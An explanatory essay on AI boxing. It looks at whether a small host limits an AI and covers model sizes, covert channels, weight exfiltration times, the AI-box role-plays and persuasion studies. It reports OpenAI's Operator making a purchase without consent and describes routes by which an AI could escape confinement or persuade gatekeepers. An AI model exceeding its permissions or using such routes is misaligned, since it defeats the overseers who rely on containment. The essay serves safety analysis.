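# Does confining an AI to a small physical object limit its practical influence?

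## What confinement, size and influence mean here

AI confinement, or boxing, means keeping an AI on a particular machine and restricting what passes between it and the outside. A machine running a powerful AI can be as small as a thick book. NVIDIA sells a computer, the DGX Spark, that by its own figures measures 150 by 150 by 50.5 millimetres and weighs 1.2 kilograms. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, an Ethernet socket, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. NVIDIA's product page, *DGX Spark*, advertises it for running "always-on AI agents from your desk" and for models of up to 200 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model.

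Most people could lift this object with one hand, and anyone can unplug it. Whether that limits what the AI inside can do depends on what "confined to a small object" means. The phrase covers at least four situations: the machine is small, the AI cannot move itself, no other copy of the AI exists, or little information can get in and out. People often imagine these together, but in practice one can occur without the others.

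### Four meanings of a small box

The host is the physical machine on which an AI's computation runs. A small host has less memory and draws less power than a data centre, a large collection of networked servers, so it runs smaller models or runs models more slowly. Its size does not determine its connections. The DGX Spark's Ethernet socket carries up to ten billion bits a second, and it would work the same way on a much larger machine.

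In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated confining an AI ("boxing") separately from giving it slow hardware or reduced memory ("stunting"), according to John Danaher's commentary on the book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because too much of it leaves ordinary, dumb software and too little leaves an AI capable enough to overcome the handicap.

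Immobility is a separate matter, since a chatbot has no arms or wheels whether it runs in a vast data centre or on a desk. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), a paper on how lawmakers might decide which systems to regulate, describes physical interaction as using sensors to perceive surroundings and effectors to manipulate them, and adds that only embodied systems can cause physical harm directly. Other systems need someone or something to act for them. Some models turn camera images and written instructions into motor commands for a robot, and the host computer doesn't have to be inside that robot.

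A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that people can copy like any other file. At four bits per parameter, a model of 200 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit cable could carry to another machine in about 80 seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights. Such a model may run on a small machine in a locked room while thousands of identical copies run elsewhere.

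A language model can run on a small device without being confined to it. *Less Is More* (2026) describes Palabrita, a word game that runs its language model on the player's phone. On the test phone, a Google Pixel 7 Pro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters generates 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and no data about the player's game leaves the device. But the model was downloaded, so destroying the phone would destroy one copy and leave the original intact.

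The remaining meaning concerns channels, which are any paths by which information enters or leaves the host, including conversations with people. A channel's bandwidth is the number of bits it carries per second. Danaher describes the extreme form of what Bostrom called informational containment, in which an AI receives questions through a teletype, an old-fashioned text terminal, and may only answer yes or no, giving one bit per answer. A host's size doesn't determine its bandwidth, since the computer behind the teletype could fill a warehouse and the book-sized box on the desk can have high-bandwidth channels.

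An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other computers. People often equate it with isolation, but it leaves in place the screen, the keyboard, the memory sticks that staff carry in and out, and the staff themselves. In his discussion of physical containment, Bostrom adds a less obvious path, radio waves from the processor itself, which a metal enclosure would block. Danaher reports that Bostrom worried mostly about what the designers of such measures would fail to think of. Bostrom also expected sponsors to resent the loss of usefulness.

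### The device and the terminal

A phone with a chatbot app usually connects to an AI hosted elsewhere rather than containing one. *lm-Meter* (2025), a paper on timing language models that run on devices, notes that products such as ChatGPT rely mainly on cloud servers, which users reach over the internet, because the models are so large and need so much computation. The phone is a terminal that sends the user's words to a data centre and displays the reply. The host is hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, so breaking the phone does nothing to the model.

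Many devices run some AI models locally and use others on remote servers. In June 2026 Apple introduced five models for its products. Two run on the device: one with 3 billion parameters, and one with 20 billion that activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers. Apple assigns its most demanding work, including "agentic tool use and complex reasoning", to a server model that runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, describes Apple as using the local model where it can and the external one otherwise.

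So the same phone may be the host for one request and a terminal for the next, and it looks the same either way. This weakens any reassurance drawn from the phone's size, because a model gets things done outside the conversation by using tools, and Apple says that this work goes to the data centre. Anyone arguing that a small device limits an AI's influence must first establish that the AI runs on the device.

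### From output to effect

An AI's output is only data, such as text, images or commands. The AI's practical influence consists of the changes in the world that result from that output, whoever or whatever carries them out. The output passes through a channel to an intermediary, which is a person, company or machine outside the host that acts on it. The chain therefore has four links: output, channel, intermediary and effect.

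The chain is easy to see with agents, which are AI models set up to take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as to answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the things agents can do with little or no human oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a policy report about people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI, describes a small incident involving OpenAI's agent Operator. A user told Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible steps.

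In a purchase of that kind, the output is a series of clicks and form entries, and the channel is a web connection. The intermediaries are a shop, a payment company and a courier, none of which needs to know that a machine placed the order. The effect is a parcel on a doorstep and a charge on somebody's card, although the agent never physically handled anything.

The chain can fail at several points. The host may be too weak to compute anything worth acting on, and the object's size affects this limit most directly. If a model writes muddled instructions, it will get muddled results however many people are ready to follow them.

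An AI's influence may be limited because its channel to the outside world carries too little or leads to the wrong places. *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the resources and opportunities through which an AI can affect the world "affordances", and what its operators authorise it to do with them "permissions". An AI without access to an e-mail system cannot send e-mail, however well it writes. An AI with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. The *Playbook* recommends limiting both affordances and permissions to what the task strictly needs, because researchers do not agree on which abilities make an AI dangerous, or at what level, whereas an operator can list what a system may reach and shorten that list immediately.

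The intermediary may also decline. A person can ignore a strange request, and refusing such requests is the job of a gatekeeper, a person who talks to a confined AI and decides what to let out. A server, by contrast, generally executes any command that arrives with valid credentials. However, the *Playbook* warns that an advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access, in which case the AI would loosen a limit that depends on human judgement.

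Finally, somebody may cut the link or destroy the host. How much this achieves depends on when it happens, and someone first has to notice that something is wrong. The *Playbook* separates the difficulty of preventing further unintended actions from the difficulty of interrupting a harmful process that has already begun. Pulling the cable deals with further actions by that copy on that host, but it does not recall the courier or affect a copy of the weights on another machine.

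### From Lampson's note to AI boxing

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) defined the confinement problem as running a program so that it can pass information to nobody except its caller. He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still leak the data to the program's owner. Bad results at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no trace.

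His examples start with obvious ones, such as a file that the owner collects later, and become stranger. The service might encode data in its bill, since the owner must receive a copy. Strict rules on the bill's format could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would be much harder. The service might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time could read a message in the machine's changing speed. This signal is faint and noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

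Lampson sorted the paths into three groups: storage that other programs can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Total isolation, under which the confined program never calls any other program, would close them all. He judged it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. His more workable rules let a confined program call others if they are trusted or also confined, and let the customer determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For customers who could accept some leakage, he offered the less demanding option of limiting how much the covert channels could carry.

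Lampson's problem differs from AI boxing in an important way. His program could do harm only by disclosing data to an accomplice outside, and he counted whatever it told the customer as safe. With a powerful AI, the customer is the person at risk because the answers themselves may persuade or instruct, and Lampson's rules would not block those answers even if they were perfectly enforced.

The idea of confinement was gradually extended from programs to AIs. In 1986 Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested confining machines of more than human ability so that people could study and use their output safely. The writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a confined mind much faster than its keepers would find a way to free itself, and others later role-played conversations between a confined AI and its keeper. Bostrom proposed in 2008 an oracle, a confined AI that may only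 answer questions. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed confinement in 2010 as a "leakproof" singularity. Yampolskiy's response, *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), defined the "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that he hoped would gain time. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, traced the question back to Lampson and described another covert channel, through which an AI could signal in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

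The entry on boxing on LessWrong, a forum where much of the informal debate took place, separates the problem of preventing an AI from interacting with the world from the problem of preventing it from convincing people to let it out. Lampson had worked on something close to the first problem and had no reason to consider the second.

Papers on the subject use "confinement" and "containment" differently. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) uses "containment" to mean preventing an AI of roughly human breadth from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, and keeping tests of it trustworthy. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box or restrictive code, and "containment" for those measures together with any in the rest of the world. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence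 Containment* (2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. The wider sense of "containment" is still useful because some proposals protect whatever the AI's output might reach, without changing the AI's box.

Most of these writers doubted that confinement could hold a very capable AI for long. Chalmers thought a system that let no information out "impossible, or at least pointless", since nobody could learn anything from it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which collects arguments of this kind, also cites a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their argument is roughly that if a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original finishes. A procedure that could detect the harm could therefore also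 tell whether the original finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that in general. The proof does not rule out a sound judgement about a particular program, and a person can unplug a cable without making one.

### Which limit each case tests

General arguments can answer only part of the question, so it helps to look at cases, each of which mostly tests one limit. A 300-gram computer that runs a language model tests what fits in a small object. Vinge's prisoner and the role-plays test whether conversation alone is enough to get past a gatekeeper. The oracle tests bandwidth, meaning how much a few permitted words can bring about. Gang leaders who give orders from their cells are human, but they test the role of willing intermediaries because their bodies are confined far more thoroughly than their messages. Stuxnet, a piece of sabotage software, tests the air gap.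 The AI shopkeeper tests intermediaries who work for pay, without loyalty to the AI or fear of it. The incidents of 2026, in which test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, test whether a link that everyone believes is cut really is. The proposal to guard physical infrastructure tests how much an AI's effects can be limited without changing its output.

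## A 300-gram computer that runs a large language model

An object's size limits the AI inside it most directly by limiting memory and power. Companies now sell pocket-sized computers for running language models, which makes this limit easier to measure. The start-up Tiiny AI (2025) announced one, the Pocket Lab, in December 2025. It measures 14.2 by 8 by 2.53 centimetres, weighs about 300 grams and typically draws 65 watts, roughly what a laptop charger supplies. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and a one-terabyte drive. The company says it runs models of up to 120 billion parameters without an internet connection.

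In January 2026 Tiiny AI showed the device at the CES trade fair and claimed more than 20 tokens a second for models of that size. Alex Ziskind, who reviews computers on YouTube, later made a video in which he ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on it, at slightly below the claimed speed. Geeky Gadgets, a technology site, reports that the unit weighed 305 grams and reached up to 18 tokens a second. digifella's *Tiiny AI Pocket Lab* (2026), a machine-written summary of the same video, puts the speed at 18.86. This is only one reviewer's test, and Geeky Gadgets does not mention who supplied the unit.

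The model is also fairly capable. Tiiny AI compares the Pocket Lab's best models to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI made a stronger claim, that gpt-oss-120b achieves "near-parity" with o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*). OpenAI had released o4-mini, one of its better reasoning models, less than four months before gpt-oss-120b.

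### Fitting a model into memory

The memory that a model's weights need is a simple product:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter. At that size, 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantization, reduces this to 60 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the model in Ziskind's test, most of them stored at 4.25 bits, and a file size of about 65 gigabytes.

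That leaves the Pocket Lab around 15 gigabytes for everything else, including the operating system and the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes about 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is 7% more than a gigabyte) for a typical model handling 8,000 tokens, and 15 gibibytes for one that reasons for 20,000. A small memory therefore limits how much text a model can handle at once, including its own reasoning, as well as which models the machine can load. Geeky Gadgets adds that the owner may have to unload one model before loading another.

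Rounding a model's parameters more coarsely saves more memory but makes the model worse. VIDRAFT's *POCKET* describes models the developer cut down for phones and cheap computers. The full model has about 35 billion parameters and takes 21 gigabytes at roughly 4 bits each. A 13-gigabyte version keeps 88% of its quality by the developer's measure. To reach about 5 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, VIDRAFT also removed parts of the model that a single language rarely uses. Half of these parts handled 94% of the work for Korean text. Such cuts reduced quality more in English. When VIDRAFT rounded the English version to about one bit throughout, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 81%. Keeping the most heavily used parts at higher precision reduced the rise to 36%.

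Larger models have run on small machines in the same way. Amir (2026), in *This tiny AMD PC just ran a massive 397B AI Model*, reports that Longsys ran a model with 397 billion parameters on a small PC with 128 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would need almost 200 gigabytes, so Longsys must have used fewer than 2.6 bits per parameter or left some of the weights on the drive.

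A computer with too little memory for a model can leave the weights on its drive and run the model more slowly. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project that slowly runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of memory, though that model is too big for the Pocket Lab's drive. A developer also got a much smaller language model working on a $10 microcontroller, a simple chip of the kind found in household appliances. It generates almost 10 tokens a second, according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*. But it has only 28.9 million parameters and writes text in the style of simple children's stories, an example of how little a very small host can offer.

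### How fast the answers come

To produce a token, the processor has to read the weights it needs out of memory. For one user at a time this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor, sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The DGX Spark, the book-sized computer described earlier, has a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, according to NVIDIA. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so if it had 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the computer would have to read 60 gigabytes from memory per token. It could then produce at most about 4.5 tokens a second.

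The model in Ziskind's test avoids most of this reading because it is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into separate blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters are active at a time. At 4.25 bits each, those would take up 2.7 gigabytes, but the real figure is nearer 5 because the released file stores the parameters outside the expert blocks at about 16 bits, and nearly every token uses most of them. With less to read, the DGX Spark's ceiling rises to about 55 tokens a second.

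Tiiny AI's announcement lists no memory bandwidth for the Pocket Lab, but the test allows a rough estimate. At 18 tokens a second and 5 gigabytes per token, the machine moves 90 gigabytes a second, or perhaps half that if its software compresses the remaining parameters. With the same bandwidth, a dense model of 120 billion parameters would produce one or two tokens a second at best, so the device's usable speed comes largely from the design of the model.

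The formula gives only an upper bound on speed. VIDRAFT compared its own mixture of experts with a dense model of 27 billion parameters that scored about the same on a test of everyday reasoning. On the same processor, the mixture read less than a fifth as much data per token (0.66 gigabytes against 3.5) but was only 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which would allow some 670 tokens a second from gpt-oss-120b. *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, an August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's open models, reports 128 on H100 hardware.

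So the Pocket Lab was about seven times slower than a server running the same model. Whether this matters depends on the task. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so 18 tokens a second is about 800 words a minute, more than three times as fast as most people read. Someone chatting with the device would rarely have to wait for it. But a model that first reasons for 20,000 tokens would take 18 minutes to start answering on the Pocket Lab and under three on the server. Slowness limits an AI most when its advantage is having more time to think than its keepers, as with Vinge's imagined prisoner.

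### What a data centre adds

Companies run their leading models on much larger machines. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a wardrobe-sized server that AI companies began installing in large numbers in 2025, links 72 graphics processors with a total of about 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, nearly 170 times as much as the Pocket Lab has. It draws about 120 kilowatts, over 1,800 times as much power as the Pocket Lab.

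A single conversation doesn't use all of that. The server handles many users' requests together and can apply each block of weights it reads to many of them, so its total output is far greater than the speed any one user sees. Much of the difference between the rack and the pocket computer is therefore in how many copies can work at once (see the later case on guarding infrastructure).

The rest is room for bigger models. Developers of leading models mostly keep their parameter counts secret, but Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion parameters for the version of GPT-4 current in June 2023, a number OpenAI has not published. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model would take 900 gigabytes, eleven times what the Pocket Lab holds.

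Even so, models small enough for cheap hardware outperformed GPT-4 within two years. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 31% and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of the model in the Pocket Lab, at 62%. The smaller model came out in August 2025 and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. It has about 21 billion parameters, one-eightieth as many as GPT-4, but better training more than made up for the difference.

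### How far small hosts trail the frontier

Epoch AI used comparisons like this to estimate how long the best models' abilities take to reach home computers. In 2025 it found that models running on one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first calculated the largest model each card could hold, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter plus the cache and about 2 gibibytes for other software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32. They then took the best open models under those limits, fitted a straight line to their scores over time, and did the same for the best models of any kind. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the two lines.

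The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 on an index that combines several tests, including those two. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond, and in July 2025 a model from LG with 32 billion parameters scored 74%.

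Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, since developers can't prepare for strangers' questions as easily as for a published type of exam. But LM Arena measures which answers people like, and those aren't always correct. In one respect, the method also tends to overstate the lag for a device like the Pocket Lab, which has more memory and less bandwidth than a gaming card. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a device, but the method puts them at a disadvantage by considering only models whose weights fit entirely on the card.

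This lag is separate from the lag for open-weight models in general, many of which need a server. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that general lag at 5 to 22 months. We can infer little about a pocket computer from that range, because anyone may download a 1.5-terabyte model but few people own a machine that runs it at a useful speed.

If the 2025 lag still held in December 2026, a gaming card could run a model as good as the best available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. Size would then limit the AI relative to other AIs, because whoever owns a data centre can always run something better. This matters when the AI faces other AIs, such as a stronger model that checks its output. But many tasks have a fixed difficulty. Writing a convincing e-mail to a supplier takes about the same skill this year as last year, and once a model small enough for the box can do it, it can still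 do it when better models exist elsewhere.

If a small computer is connected to a network, an agent running on it can also send its hardest questions to a larger model on a server, much as Apple's phones already do. The small computer's memory then limits only the computation done on the device.

### The brain as a small computer

Nothing in physics prevents general intelligence from fitting inside an object that a person can carry. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, slightly more than a DGX Spark, and runs on about 20 watts, less than a third of the Pocket Lab's power.

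It is less clear how much computing power a machine would need to do the same. Joseph Carlsmith estimated this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between these cells, and a signal passes through each about once a second or less often. If imitating each signal takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another method estimates an upper limit on the brain's computation from its 20-watt power use and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit.

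Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. Tiiny AI advertises about 190 trillion (1.9 × 10¹⁴) operations a second for the Pocket Lab. That is a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure, nineteen times the bottom of the range from counting signals, and about one five-hundredth of the top. The comparison is loose because chip makers quote peak rates for arithmetic on very low-precision numbers, and a language model runs at only a fraction of the peak because reading from memory slows it down.

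Memory may be the harder part. If each synapse stored just one byte, the brain would hold at least 100 terabytes, more than a thousand times what the Pocket Lab has. The brain also keeps its memory where it does its processing, so it doesn't have to move weights across a narrow connection. Nobody knows how much of this detail an artificial mind would need. Carlsmith also stressed that the right software might be very hard to create, and enough operations per second are no help without it. The brain is proof that a small object can be generally intelligent, but we can't infer from it when, or whether, a 300-gram computer built from today's kind of chips will be.

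### Whether the object contains the AI

The AI isn't only in the device, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. The Pocket Lab's models arrive as downloads, over Wi-Fi according to digifella, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under a licence that lets anyone copy it. Smashing the device would leave the other copies intact, as with the word game on the phone.

If a model exists in only one place, however, the question is how long its weights take to copy. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, a 60-gigabyte file takes 80 minutes and a terabyte takes about 22 hours.

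A large file is therefore easier to guard, because a slow enough connection gives staff days or months to notice a theft. In May 2025, Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. The following table gives copying times for four models at 100 megabits a second and at a thousandth of that rate. The slower rate is an illustration, and Anthropic's actual limits may differ.

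| Model | File size | Time at 100 megabits/s | Time at 0.1 megabits/s | Memory it runs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDRAFT's Korean phone model | 5.1 GB | 7 minutes | 5 days | 8 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.7 GB | 18 minutes | 13 days | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 87 minutes | 2 months | 80 GB |
| The model Colibrì runs | 1.5 TB | 33 hours | 3.8 years | 25 GB, slowly |

Shrinking an AI to fit in a small object weakens it somewhat, but also makes it harder to keep there, because smaller models are quicker to copy and can run on more machines. A model that needs a rack of servers can only run where somebody owns one, and the owner would probably notice a stranger's program taking up most of the memory. A 5-gigabyte model can run on many phones and laptops.

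A copy of the model can get out only if a person, such as a thief or a careless employee, or the AI itself sends it. Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute have found models increasingly able to carry out the steps needed to copy themselves in simplified tests, but these tests are weaker evidence of what models could do against well-defended systems. A model without any connection can't send its weights anywhere, however small the file, but it can still talk to the person using it.

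## Vinge's prisoner and the AI-box role-plays

An AI that can only talk to people can change the world only by getting a listener to do something. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought this would be enough. Replying to Drexler, he called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and offered a thought experiment to show why.

Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. Since only data leaves the house, the escape must depend on something the masters read and act on, such as advice that frees the prisoner when they follow it.

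Those few years pass in minutes outside the house. One minute for the masters is a million minutes for the prisoner, or about 1.9 years, and one hour is about 114 years. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would still give the prisoner more than 57,000 years.

The argument holds only if extra thinking time produces the insight needed to escape, the masters act on the prisoner's advice, and they can't tell harmful advice from useful advice before they act.

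### What extra thinking time buys

Vinge himself raised the main doubt about speed. He called a mind of human quality that simply runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. At the prisoner's speed, those thousand years would take under nine hours of outside time. But the prisoner in the house is as clever as the masters, and people do solve hard problems when they have years to think. So Vinge's assumption is plausible for any problem that a person could solve by thought alone.

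Persuading someone is only partly a problem of that kind. The prisoner has to learn what the masters want and distrust, mostly from their replies, which arrive at the masters' speed. If a master takes 30 seconds to type an answer, the prisoner waits almost a year. A two-hour conversation lasts 228 years for the prisoner, but if the master replies once a minute, the prisoner still sees only 120 replies, as many as a slow prisoner would. The prisoner can use the extra time to prepare far more between messages, but gets no new evidence about whether the preparation will work on this particular master.

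No current model converses anywhere near a million times faster than a person. The pocket computer in the previous section writes only a few times faster than most people read. But the 2026 experiments described below show that much smaller speed advantages matter, for a simpler reason than the one Vinge had in mind.

### The role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, began testing whether an AI could use words alone to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. People had told him that an AI in sealed hardware would be safe because the person at the terminal could always say no. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to persuade them to release him.

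After two games, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI's player may say anything, true or false, but may not offer money or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may argue, refuse without giving a reason or drop out of character. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to get out. In this respect the game is harder for the AI than Vinge's scenario, where advice that freed the prisoner without the masters' knowledge would count as a success.

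Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper must decide without consulting friends. The AI's player also determines the result of any test within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can announce one and it counts as real. The gatekeeper therefore can't check the AI's claims, and the game tests only whether the gatekeeper will act on them.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. People then offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

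Others have repeated the game with similarly mixed results. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he approached himself, and won many but not all of them. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. The two losses described there had higher stakes, with $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. They lasted two and a half hours and five hours.

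Before playing, these two gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2% and at less than 1%. Both gatekeepers won, but afterwards they put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80% and 90%. One had insisted on changing the rules so that the gatekeeper, rather than the AI's player, determined the facts of the story, and he thought he would have lost without the change. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) describes a game in which a gatekeeper who had expected to win gave in after more than two hours.

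### How much the games prove

The players agree to reveal only the outcome, so outsiders can't see why a gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read a transcript could say that those words wouldn't have worked on them. He has a point, since people are poor judges of what would persuade them, as Tuxedage's opponents discovered. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether what worked on the gatekeepers would work on a real guard or only in a game.

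In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. This partly answers the suspicion that he picked easy opponents. Still, anyone who volunteers for a two-hour game is unusually curious about what the AI will say, and a guard hired for the job might not be.

The stakes are harder to defend. A gatekeeper who loses $10 has risked almost nothing, whereas a real one might lose a job or, if the AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky fears, much more. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three with higher stakes, and the gatekeeper who lost that one said afterwards that curiosity about his methods had mattered more than the money. Tuxedage lost both of the $750 games. These are too few games to establish a trend, and one had altered rules, but they suggest that gatekeepers resist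 better when they have more to lose. On the other hand, a real AI might offer a real cure, and it might be much more persuasive than either player.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the claim he set out to test, that no words could change a determined gatekeeper's mind, because a single honest loss is enough to refute it. But they provide no useful estimate of how often a trained gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky now puts less weight on persuasion. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintains that a sufficiently smart AI could probably win over even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but bases its main argument on the influence that useful advice has by itself.

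### Measuring persuasion by AI

Researchers have since measured how well AI models persuade people, using control groups and much larger samples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

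The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a fixed 200-word message it had written.

Information made the most difference to how persuasive a model was. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive.

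The experiments also showed that a model does not have to be large, or need a large host, to be persuasive. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. A model with 8 billion parameters, which would take up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, moved opinion by about 6 points. The researchers raised this to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, by generating at least a dozen candidate replies each time and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the improved system would not have fitted in a small box.

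### AI against paid human persuaders

For some time it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference across earlier studies. Results depended heavily on the setting, and models did better in a conversation than with a single message.

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to a particular answer. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the recommended answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was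 a person.

When the recommended answer was wrong, the figures fell to 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. These figures still overstate the persuaders' influence, since some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Claude's influence also weakened during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. The researchers attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. Vinge's masters might make the same discovery if they could test the prisoner's advice on small matters first, but such tests would not expose a prisoner who gave good advice until the one occasion that mattered.

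The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary members of the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger persuaders, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

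The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, more than 500 times as fast. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

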